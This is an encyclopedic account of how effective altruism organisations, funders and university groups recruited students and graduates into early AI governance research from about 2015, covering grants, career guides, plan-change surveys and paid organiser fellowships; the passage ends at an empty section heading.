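# How effective altruism recruited people into early AI governance research

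## The movement, its funder and the young field of AI governance

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. It took shape in Oxford between 2009 and 2011, at first mainly among people who gave part of their income to charity. AI governance is the study and practice of how societies make decisions about AI, through laws, institutions, norms and company rules. From about 2015, organisations linked to EA used career advice, university groups, research fellowships and paid placements in policy jobs to steer students and recent graduates into AI governance, then a very small field. Much of the money came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

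### From charity to AI

An early argument in the movement came from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, who compared programmes for improving health in poor countries. He found that their cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who did not compare them could easily lose 99% of the possible benefit. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls Ord's work a key early paper. If charities differ that much, whole problems may too, and people in the movement began to compare problems.

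They applied a three-part test that Coefficient Giving (2025) still uses to choose its causes. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since an extra dollar goes further where there is less. Tractability is how much additional funding can contribute to progress. Lead poisoning is an example of the test working well. Lead accounts for around 1 million deaths a year, but philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for malaria or tuberculosis. After food inspectors in Bangladesh acted on lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found blood lead levels roughly 30% lower.

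80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice charity, carried the test over from money to working lives. A framework for ranking problems lies at the core of its recommendations, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. In arithmetical form the framework is a product of three ratios:

good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % more workers) × (% more workers ÷ extra worker)

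The inner terms cancel, and the ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness accounts for most of the pull towards small fields. One newcomer adds 2% to a field of 50 people, while one newcomer to a field of 50,000 adds 0.002%. If the two problems were equally large and equally tractable, the person in the small field would do a thousand times as much good. But the smaller field may be less tractable, and may have only 50 people because nobody knows what another person could usefully do.

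Few problems rank above existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, on importance. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), estimated the stakes in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Much of the case for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, rests on arithmetic of this kind. Readers may reject the argument if they doubt that possible people count as much as living ones, or if they distrust multiplying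 tiny probabilities by enormous numbers. Open Philanthropy never based all its grants on the argument, and it continued to fund malaria vaccine trials, farm animal welfare and housing reform.

AI entered the movement as one existential risk among several. It looked large, because a system more capable than people might escape their control, and neglected, because hardly anyone worked on it. The case for its tractability was weaker, because nothing measured the chance of an AI catastrophe the way a blood test measures lead exposure. Coefficient Giving, using bioterrorism as its example, acknowledges that it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison when the final goal is that hard to measure. A person's verdict on AI therefore depended heavily on their priors, the beliefs they held before studying the question, about how soon advanced AI would come and how badly it might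 go. In this history, "shared priors" are chiefly the beliefs that advanced AI may come soon and may be catastrophic. A group can come to share priors by admitting people who already agree or by persuading those it admits, and critics have accused the movement's recruiters of selecting people who already agreed.

### AI governance from 2014 to 2018

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risk to a wide public. It began in 2009 as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk and grew into a book of its own. FHI researchers had already worked out two of the ideas behind it. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence does not guarantee decent behaviour. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, which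 could bring them into conflict with people. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Sandberg reports that FHI's funding rose substantially afterwards.

Most of the early work was on the technical problem of control, but a method for building safe AI would not help if developers had reasons to skip it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled competing teams that trade safety for speed and found that a winner-takes-all prize can push them to rush. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had started a research group on the politics of AI at Yale, joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. Researchers at the institute or close to it then produced a survey asking AI experts when they expected human-level AI, a report by Jeffrey Ding on China's AI capabilities, a report on malicious uses of AI, and Dafoe's 2018 research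 agenda. With the programme and the agenda, Sandberg writes, "the field had a name, a plan, and a home at FHI". He worked at FHI for most of its life and warns that his history is not unbiased, so his account of its central role should be read with some caution.

Recruits had few other places to go. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded at Cambridge in 2012, and its first executive director had been FHI's administrator. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened there in 2016, also with FHI's involvement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gave grants and ran conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in 2017. Lawyers and technology-policy scholars elsewhere studied other parts of AI governance, such as privacy, robots and automated decisions. Very few of them studied systems much more powerful than those of the day, and the movement wanted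 to recruit people to do that.

Universities had no ready supply of people for AI governance research. Its early publications were spread across different fields. *Racing to the Precipice* appeared in *AI & Society*, a paper by Bostrom on openness in *Global Policy*, and the expert survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, while the research agenda was published as a report. There was no obvious degree for the work either, and the doctoral students whom FHI began to support in 2018 were in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects. Sandberg remarks that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these.

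Hiring was difficult for the same reason. Bostrom told Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he wanted "brainpower especially", and then people able to work where no clear methodology yet existed, an ability no diploma certifies. FHI's job advertisements drew plenty of applicants, but Sandberg recalls that they often seemed too narrow and too little interested in connecting their research with other people's. In 2018 the institute therefore launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years there to learn. Others joined in more unusual ways. Carrick Flynn, who appears in the photograph of the governance programme's launch team, had come over with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks.

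### The organisations and the money between them

The founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism set it up in 2011 as an umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income. They coined the term "effective altruism" in the process. The Centre's *Our history* lists the Global Priorities Project, a joint project with FHI, in 2014; the EA Global conferences from 2015; and the first Community Building Grants, which pay for local organising, in 2018.

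Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, founded 80,000 Hours in July 2011 under the name High Impact Careers. It first strongly emphasised earning to give, or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Around 2015 it turned towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy, which made it matter to AI governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it $1,125,000 and described the grant as one of a small number for organisations that expand and support the effective altruism community. The stated purpose was to enlarge the movement, so AI governance would gain only to the extent that the larger movement sent people there. Open Philanthropy had given it more than $9.8 million in total by March 2022, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, and gave another $6.6 million in October 2024. The organisation became independent of its parent charity, Effective Ventures, in April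 2025. Its boards, announced in 80,000 Hours (2025), included the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief operating officer and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had once managed 80,000 Hours' advising.

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, before the movement had a name, with money from the technology author and philanthropist James Martin. For some years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Up to 2016, by Sandberg's figures, 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the reinsurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and up to £13.3 million in 2018. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the 2018 gift the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. According to Good Ventures, the foundation behind the gift, its largest parts were for a training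 programme, biosecurity research and the Governance of AI Program, so it paid for recruits as well as research. Much of the money went unspent because the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak and closed on 16 April 2024.

The founding of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) can reasonably be dated to several different years. Its own account starts with Dafoe's Yale group in 2016. The Oxford programme followed in 2017 and was named a centre in 2018. In 2021 it left Oxford to become an independent nonprofit. GovAI told the movement at the time that Dafoe had an offer of a senior post at the AI company DeepMind, the university would not let him hold both jobs, and the centre's Oxford status depended on his appointment. It added that a nonprofit would have far less administration. Sandberg mentions only the bureaucracy. By July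 2022 Open Philanthropy had given GovAI almost $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund a little more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism had launched, a little more than $170,000, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, grew out of a 2011 meeting between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who were setting up Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* describes how their joint project began as GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and gained full independence in 2017. For most of that time, its staff say in Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), they worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". In practice, Tuna and Moskovitz's fortune funded the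 grants to 80,000 Hours, FHI and GovAI. The organisation had directed over $4 billion to all causes by mid-2025, and in its own account of its grants it says that from 2015 it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the Future Fund was a second large source of money. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange co-founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the fund in February and planned to give at least $100 million within months to projects to improve the long-term future, including work on AI. Nick Beckstead, who ran it, had been Open Philanthropy's investigator for both the 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours and the 2018 awards to FHI, so the new money was partly guided by the same judgement. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and the company filed for bankruptcy the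 next day; a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Some grantees never received money they had counted on, and others faced the prospect of having to return it. The collapse also affected the leadership of 80,000 Hours, which appointed a new chief executive only in January 2024, after what it called a prolonged period of interim arrangements. AI governance became more dependent on Open Philanthropy than before.

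### Four routes into the field

A recruitment pipeline is a series of steps that takes a person from first contact with an idea to a job working on it. In AI governance, a typical recruit might first have read career advice, which was available online to people who knew nobody in the movement. The best-known example is Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, written for 80,000 Hours. At university, the recruit could join an effective altruism group and take its introductory fellowship, an unpaid discussion course lasting several weeks. After graduating, they could take a research fellowship, a paid, fixed-term post in which a newcomer does a supervised research project. GovAI, for example, offers three-month fellowships. A policy fellowship is a placement in a government office or think tank for which an outside body pays the salary. The Horizon Institute for Public Service arranges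 these in Washington.

Few careers followed this whole sequence. Many people used only one of these routes, and many used none. Dafoe was already an academic at Yale when he took up the subject. GovAI noted in 2021 that most members of its community worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, and it now invites fellowship applications from experienced policy professionals as well as beginners. A student could also finish an introductory fellowship and go to work on malaria, or on something unconnected to the movement. The steps did not all exist at the same time. In 2015 a student could find the career advice and, at some universities, an effective altruism group, but FHI's Research Scholars Programme did not start until 2018.

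## Career advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours gives free career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. A reader interested in AI could start with an article about the problem, then use the organisation's career guide, podcast and job board, speak to an adviser, and sometimes get an introduction to an employer. The organisation kept figures for each stage, but most of them cover all its causes together, so they give only a loose upper limit on the number of people it sent into AI governance.

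### From an article to an employer

Readers would naturally start with a problem profile, an article explaining why one problem deserves more people. In the profile on AI, staff applied the movement's three-part test and judged from recent experience that steady progress was possible. The career guide covered how to choose work in general, including how to build career capital (the skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs easier to get). Staff stopped updating the guide in April 2019 because they thought a new series of articles reflected their views better, and the time people spent reading the guide fell steeply. Yet more than a quarter of the people who found 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 and then changed their plans named the old guide as an influence. Staff published a second edition in 2023.

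80,000 Hours says it has put much more effort and money into finding new readers since the start of 2022. It spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship in two and a half years (80,000 Hours, 2025). An internal analysis then found that the advertisements were not attracting promising users cheaply enough, and the organisation cut the budget. The 2025 review also gives the latest estimates of yearly totals for each service, some of which differ from those published earlier.

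| Stage | What staff counted | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Visits | 3,451,562 | 4,585,338 | 6,610,707 |
| Podcast | Hours of listening | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Job board | Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
| Advice | Applications | 909 | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advice | Calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Introductions to employers | Searches for candidates | none reported | none reported | 129 |

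People spent 157,239 hours on 80,000 Hours' web articles in 2024, or about a minute and a half per visit, so few visits can have included reading a long career guide. Podcast listeners spent more than twice as many hours.

The job board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024. Staff know of 142 people who took up a job, grant or volunteer project that year after finding it there, or about one for every 6,800 clicks. The organisation thinks the true number could be up to three times higher, because people report late or never.

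Advisers discuss a person's plans and may put them in touch with people in the field. Applications rose tenfold between 2020 and 2024 while calls rose less than fivefold, so the number of calls per 100 applications fell from 31 to 14. The average usefulness rating was 6.03 out of 7 in 2024, but it covers only people the advisers had selected for a call.

The last and smallest stage is recommending candidates to employers who are hiring. Staff draw up lists of candidates but do not pitch the job to them or assess them. They began in 2018 and stopped in January 2021 because early data suggested that advice calls did more good for the money. They resumed in 2023, after the number of AI jobs had grown and staff had come to think it more likely that transformative AI would come soon, which made them favour programmes with quick results. By mid-2025 they had run 491 searches and had learned of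 24 placements in which the search made some difference, or about one for every twenty searches. These searches are mostly for employers in AI safety and governance, whereas the other totals cover every cause and count a click on a malaria vacancy the same as a click on one at GovAI.

### Counting changed careers

80,000 Hours most wanted to know how many people had changed their plans because of it. Its first findings had little to do with AI. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) covered 107 people who had made significant changes, of whom 39 were earning to give. They expected to donate over £2.5 million in three years and credited 80,000 Hours with £700,000 of that.

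For *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), 80,000 Hours staff asked users whether engaging with the service had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and offered one respondent a $200 prize. They received 218 responses, and 85 people said yes. Staff then checked those answers against their own definition of a significant plan change. In a later review, 80,000 Hours defined this as a case where a person told staff that they had shifted their plans because of the organisation and expected to do more good as a result, so both criteria relied on the person's own opinion.

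Staff tried to improve on this by rating each change by how much difference they thought it would make. From 2019 they replaced the ratings with two other measures, one of which drew on detailed case studies. The staff member who ran the evaluations until late 2022 acknowledged that the case study results lagged by years, that the work took hundreds of hours, and that two people scoring the same case often disagreed. The subjects were also answering questions from the organisation's own staff and might have wanted to please them.

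The other measure had fixed criteria. It counted people who had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said the organisation had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria. If the chance was 30% for each of the 266, the expected number of changes that the organisation caused would be about 80, and if it was 100%, the number would be 266. Staff judged 19 of the cases most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive. The cases were spread over many causes.

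The way staff gathered the survey answers matters more than the arithmetic. 80,000 Hours invited anyone who had ever dealt with it to fill in a form that took about 20 minutes. According to its summary for the Centre for Effective Altruism, it advertised the survey through its newsletter, its podcast and Facebook, among other general channels. Staff also wrote to everyone they had advised, to people they had already recorded as having changed their plans, and to people named in an internal channel for news of jobs they had helped someone get. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programme had affected. The people invited were therefore disproportionately successes. To their credit, staff also wrote to some of the applicants they had turned down for advice.

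In a survey, 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as the effective altruism resource that had most influenced their career, while 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. AI safety and policy was among the world's most pressing problems for 59% of respondents. These figures don't show how much the advice changed people's views or careers. When they came across 80,000 Hours, 61% had already heard of effective altruism, so many may already have held that view of AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced the careers of 59%. Someone who read a guide, joined a university group, went to a conference and then took a job in AI policy cannot easily say which of these they could have done without. People who read the guide and forgot about it are also unlikely to spend 20 minutes on a survey form.

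Because its advisers turn most applicants away, 80,000 Hours could get better evidence by following applicants just above and just below the cutoff for a few years and comparing their careers. The two groups would have started with similar interests, though the comparison would test only the calls, not the articles or podcast. Staff weighed the user survey alongside other evidence, including the movement's own surveys and Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people in longtermist work.

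### Brundage's guide of 2017

80,000 Hours published Miles Brundage's guide to careers in AI policy in June 2017, when he was a research fellow at FHI and finishing a doctorate at Arizona State University. Wiblin (2017) interviewed him about the guide in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, the first episode of the organisation's podcast.

In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage divided AI policy into short-term and long-term problems. Short-term problems, such as liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance, already existed. Long-term problems, such as accidents with superhuman systems or a dangerous race between countries, would arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI was far more advanced. He acknowledged that the distinction was not firm, since the long-term problems might come sooner than people expected.

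Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy was specifically about highly capable future systems. He gave no count to support this, and the figure depends on where one draws the line between short-term and long-term work, which he had just said was not solid. The estimate was important to his argument because neglectedness favours whichever part of a field has the fewest people. He concluded that long-term work probably had more value, and treated short-term work mainly as a way to gain skills and credibility. A scholar of algorithmic bias might reply that the laws and regulators that deal with current systems will also have to deal with future ones. Brundage partly conceded this, writing that some of the same policy tools might apply to both.

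He listed nine places to do long-term research and thought the list was nearly comprehensive. The version now online names GovAI, the two Cambridge centres, DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center for a New American Security in Washington and Harvard's Belfer Center. The name GovAI dates from 2018, so someone has edited the list since he wrote it. He recommended DeepMind and OpenAI only for jobs in areas such as safety, security and policy. He was much less sure about government, where he suggested parts of the defence and intelligence agencies and the White House science office.

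Brundage divided AI policy work into research, jobs in government and industry, advocacy, and recruitment. He described the recruiter's job as guiding people through the options, connecting them with employers and convincing them that the field mattered. He favoured research over advocacy for the time being because there were few good proposals to advocate.

Much of his advice on preparation would have suited any policy career. He thought law would help people answer the detailed questions organisations would face and find ways to influence how companies develop AI, and that sociology and anthropology would help them understand AI's social effects. He also recommended political science, economics, philosophy, psychology and security studies, and noted that the field had too few people from security studies. Above all, he wanted people to see policy being made, and wrote that there was "no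 substitute" for working in or around governments or corporations. He advised readers to take an internship in Congress, a federal agency, a state government or a company's legal department if they could. In Britain, he suggested working for a member of parliament or joining the civil service.

Networking ranked just as high. Readers were advised to go to AI conferences, join Facebook groups on AI safety and write to organisations that had no vacancy, partly because jobs were few and partly because much of the thinking was unpublished. He told Wiblin that some of it was in internal Google Docs. The advice was sound for a young field, but it favoured anyone who already knew someone with access to those documents. After a long passage on ordinary politics, one sentence mentioned local effective altruism groups as a place to learn some of the same skills and find "like-minded collaborators".

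The guide also included a long reading list, which Brundage used as a test of interest. He wrote that being bored by all of it was probably a bad sign, while finding the topic important or seeing gaps to fill was a great one. He qualified this by saying that the heavier texts mattered mostly for research. The list included Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he called essential for long-term policy, but also White House and parliamentary reports, legal papers on robots and syllabuses on algorithmic fairness, so a person could enjoy plenty of it without any interest in superintelligence. Still, the test was a way of selecting people by their interests, and finding the topic important is closer to a belief than to an ability.

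The field was so small that the people giving career advice and those receiving it sometimes belonged to the same circle. Brundage thanked 17 people for comments, among them Dafoe, Flynn, Beckstead and Niel Bowerman, who became chief executive of 80,000 Hours in 2024. In an appendix, Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to name three people who could supervise a doctorate on the subject, but Dafoe was his only firm suggestion. Beckstead advised readers to work on a question alone for 50 to 500 hours to find out whether they could make progress.

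### The case for Washington

The next guide focused on the United States and covered many more jobs. The 80,000 Hours archive page *Long-term AI policy* lists it under the date January 2019 and the name of Bowerman, whom the organisation had hired as its specialist on AI policy careers. To prepare it, 80,000 Hours said, staff had spoken to three senior US officials, three other federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and a number of advisers, researchers and funders. They concluded that there was room for "hundreds of people" to build expertise, and recommended the path especially to Americans who could get into a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning.

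The July 2023 revision of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) argues that the US government will probably influence how companies build and use advanced AI, has few people who understand such systems, and is fairly keen to hire more. It also argues that people who join have a reasonable chance of reaching a post that matters, and that the experience is useful elsewhere if AI policy does not work out.

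The weak step in the argument is estimating one official's influence. Staff divided the government's discretionary budget by the number of people at each level, which gave $4.6 million a year for each federal employee in Washington and $142 million for each member of the senior executive service or political appointee. (Those figures imply a budget of about $1.7 trillion, though the article gives $1.2 trillion.) Staff acknowledged that this counts the same money several times over, that superiors constrain everyone, and that much of a government's power over AI would not involve spending. The article also includes officials' stories of the good they had done, which staff could not verify. The 2019 summary called a career in government a "high-risk, high-reward" option.

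### "Talent-constrained"

By 2019 some graduates had tried to follow 80,000 Hours' advice and failed. The organisation had at first emphasised earning to give, which suggested that good causes mainly lacked money, but it later said that the movement's causes were "talent-constrained", or short of able people. Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, wrote in 2019 that this had turned out to be "a very misleading phrase". Talented people, especially recent graduates who had not yet built skills on the job, could not find work at EA organisations and became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours had by then published a correction explaining that the causes were short of people with particular skills, such as the ability to do excellent AI safety research.

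Ngo thought the word "skills" might also mislead people, because influence depends on reputation, contacts and knowledge of how an institution works as well. For example, he was excited about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, largely because its head, Jason Matheny, and his team had excellent networks and knew American politics. He thought most of the best mentors for building this kind of influence were outside the movement. He guessed that new graduates take six months to two years to become more help than burden to an employer, so those who went straight to an EA organisation would achieve little in that time.

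Ngo also argued that if the movement sends everyone to the jobs it rates highest today, it will have nobody in place when its opinion changes. Politics was on the recommended list by 2019 but had not been a few years before, and some of the people who would have gone into it had presumably been talked into something else. Ngo said that many of his claims were unsubstantiated.

Michelle Hutchinson, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, replied on its behalf. She had a doctorate in philosophy and had helped to launch Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (80,000 Hours, 2022). She agreed that the great majority of the most valuable jobs were outside EA organisations. But she disagreed with building up general prestige first, for example in management consulting, which 80,000 Hours had once recommended. She thought a job at a top think tank was nearly as good a credential and a better way to find out whether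 policy suited someone. She also worried that readers of Ngo's argument would not apply to EA organisations at all, when many of the people she coached had barely heard of them. She said new graduates should expect to apply for tens of jobs before getting one.

Ngo also thought that most existing jobs in the first six of the organisation's ten priority career paths were inside an "EA bubble". Hutchinson said this was true only of the paths explicitly about EA organisations. In AI policy, she said, a person could work at FHI, but also at the RAND research institute, the Belfer Center or a government department. The published guides support her. The nine long-term employers in Brundage's guide included GovAI and the two Cambridge centres that FHI had helped to start, but the rest of the guide lists many legislatures, agencies and ordinary technology companies.

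But Ngo's complaint was mostly about what he had picked up from the students around him. He had once believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, and he could not recall reading that in any article. The people who gave out money and advice worked at EA organisations, and young people admired them, so everyone could come to want the same few jobs without anybody saying anything false. Another participant in the discussion, who had asked about ten people for advice on a career in AI strategy, said that those at the centre of the movement seemed to favour its own organisations, although few said so outright. These are two people's recollections, and neither Ngo nor Hutchinson said how many graduates had applied and failed, but they are a good reason not to judge the advice by the articles alone.

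### The turn towards AGI

Staff revised the US article in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when politicians had begun to talk about AI risk, and included quotations from President Biden and Senator Schumer. They made small changes to the summary, such as adding "potentially catastrophic risks" to the 2019 version's "long-term effects" of AI. The 2019 article had said that some roles might "one day" let people work on the most relevant policy, and staff removed "one day". They also added slowing down AI development, if it outpaced safety, to the possible aims of policy.

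In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that the whole organisation would change direction and put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. It described this as part of a larger bet that AI would advance a lot soon.

This affected every part of the service. 80,000 Hours added a section on AI to its website, including an article arguing that AGI could arrive by 2030. The job board's staff would spend less time on global health, climate change and animal welfare, and rely more on outside evaluators to find good jobs in those areas. Advisers, who had mostly waited for applications, began to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. A new video channel opened with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.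 The film had 5.1 million views by the time of the 2025 review. Some users thought the shift had begun much earlier. In *Request for input*, Arden (2022) asked on behalf of 80,000 Hours how it had influenced the movement. David Reinstein complained of "the deprioritization of nonlongtermist issues, orgs and paths", which he thought unwarranted.

80,000 Hours published the next guide to American policy, *The US AI policy landscape*, in November 2025. It advises newcomers to avoid "tunnel vision" about AI jobs and to build career capital first, even as an intern in Congress who mostly answers the telephone. On this point the organisation had moved closer to Ngo's view. The rest of the guide names particular White House offices, committees, states and think tanks, which would have been hard to do in 2017, when Brundage admitted that he did not know which part of government would matter.

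80,000 Hours now based its practical advice partly on timing. It advised readers who expected the most important decisions within three to five years to choose a short master's degree over a law degree or doctorate, apply for fellowships that led quickly into government, and consider a job on a congressional staff, where a strong performer could rise from intern to an influential post in two or three years. In 2017 Brundage had told Wiblin that an advanced degree certainly did not hurt, apart from the time it took. The 2025 guide advised most people who wanted a policy career against a doctorate, since it could take six years or more. It still treated some investment in career capital as worthwhile unless a reader was highly confident that AGI would come by about 2027, and it suggested that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful.

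The organisation has also become more selective about which jobs it considers worthwhile. Gertler (2026), in *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, referred readers to the November guide and warned that some roles are much more promising than others. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a later career review, recommends 20 or 30 informal conversations to anyone trying to enter a new part of the Washington policy world. Brundage had also advised networking, but without giving a number. The review generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, because promotion to a senior post usually takes too long. Brundage had suggested the British civil service to beginners without this caveat.

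## Effective altruism groups at universities

Effective altruism groups at universities recruited face to face, whereas few readers of 80,000 Hours ever spoke to its staff. Students ran most of the groups. Harvard's undergraduate group struggled to attract members at first, and its co-president wrote in 2014 that he had realised its idea seemed crazy. By 2023 a Harvard student had called effective altruism "a huge trend on campus". The Harvard Crimson article *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* quoted the remark from the New Yorker.

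### A year in a group

The most detailed account of a student's path through one of these groups comes from a critic, Dave Banerjee, who joined Columbia's group in his first year, served a year as its president and then left the movement. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he acknowledged that he wrote more aggressively than he first intended and that he knew other groups only through their organisers at selective American universities.

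Before term, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs a three-week programme in which an experienced mentor helps organisers plan the semester. *What Has the CEA Uni Groups Team Been up To?* (CEA Groups Team, 2024) counted 189 organisers from 34 countries in the programme that year. Once students return, groups recruit much as other student societies do. A revived group at the University of Pennsylvania held its first general meeting over pizza in a student residence, according to 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026). At Columbia, Banerjee first heard a rumour that the group was a cult, but a friend taking its introductory fellowship told him every week what he had learned, and Banerjee applied the next spring.

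The fellowship at Columbia lasted eight weeks, and a facilitator led each discussion. Banerjee listed the subjects in a parody he called exaggerated but close to the truth.

| Week | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | How much good a person can do with money and time |
| 2 | The large differences between charities |
| 3 | Concern for animals |
| 4 | Existential risk |
| 5 | Longtermism |
| 6 | AI |
| 7 | Participants' own opinions |
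| 8 | Next steps, such as conferences and retreats |

Students therefore reached AI only after hearing most of the argument for working on it. They had learned to compare causes by how much good they do, and had heard the case for counting people who don't yet exist. Anyone who rejected longtermism in the fifth week had less reason to be persuaded by the sixth. Banerjee thought the group sorted its members this way. Students convinced by the later weeks stayed, while those who cared about global health or animals could conclude that effective altruism had no place for them.

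His outline does not discuss governance separately. In the sixth week, facilitators urged participants to work on AI and cited 80,000 Hours, whose guides covered policy jobs. The movement taught governance as a separate career in a second course, which began at Cambridge.

After Banerjee finished the fellowship, he asked the organisers how to become more involved, and they told him about the EA Global conference in San Francisco and a retreat for people who wanted to build longtermist groups. Three months after he joined, the movement flew him there. He enjoyed the conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations. At the retreat almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home a longtermist who put AI safety first.

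Soon afterwards he became president and sent other students the same way, to conferences, advanced fellowships and the Global Challenges Project, which runs expenses-paid workshops on existential risk. Students who wanted to try research could apply for paid summer posts. In 2022, for example, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) opened a ten-week research fellowship to undergraduates.

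### Paying the organisers

Until 2022 CEA paid organisers at some "focus universities". In about half a year in 2021 its staff assessed more than 50 funding applications and answered 200 requests for calls, and demand for basic support more than tripled over the year. When CEA asked full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the help they had received on a scale of 1 to 7, its own services averaged 4.2 and those of other organisations 5.1. CEA closed the programme and referred organisers to Open Philanthropy for their pay. The EA Infrastructure Fund also referred most of its student applicants to Open Philanthropy, in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding*. Some new groups could still get stipends from CEA, but Open Philanthropy had become the main source of pay for organisers.

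Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship was generous by the standards of student societies, whose officers are normally unpaid. For full-time work, it offered $45,000 to $80,000 a year to undergraduates in the United States and $60,000 to $95,000 to non-undergraduates. The British ranges were £31,800 to £47,800 and £35,800 to £55,900, respectively. Group expenses commonly added $2,000 to $40,000 a year. Part-time organisers received a share of the full rate, and most organisers worked 15 hours a week or less. If a full week was 40 hours, an American undergraduate working 15 would have earned roughly $17,000 to $30,000 a year. A separate award, the Century Fellowship, gave a few people early in their careers more than $100,000 a year for two years.

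In *AMA*, Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained why the funder paid organisers and took questions from them. Zabel said organisers had to master hard subjects, lead discussions and mentor other students, often with no manager of their own. People doing work that Open Philanthropy valued also gave student groups some of the credit for their careers. Zabel was fairly confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a very strong group, rather than an average one, 5 percentage points more likely. That judgement depended on estimates of a recruit's value, which she described as rough and partly sensitive and did not publish, so outsiders could not check the calculation.

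She also worried that good pay would attract people who did not share the funder's goals. She wrote that an organiser's motives did not matter in theory if the work was good, but a group's results were hard to measure, and people who believed in the goals were more likely to stay and to keep the group to its purpose. She hoped to avoid funding "organizers who are pretending to share our goals". The funder therefore considered agreement when it chose organisers, along with other qualities. Asya Bergal put being "truth-seeking and open-minded" first among her criteria and thought an ambitious organiser who understood the ideas poorly could do more harm than a less ambitious one. She advised groups to keep a small core of members and spend their time on good discussions. By August 2022 Open Philanthropy had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly.

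Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* reports total funding of $6,798,374 for 2022 to 2024. Its list of more than 100 places includes Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, as well as Hanoi University of Science and Technology and Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The list doesn't show how much each received, or how much funded AI groups rather than general effective altruism groups.

### The governance course from Cambridge

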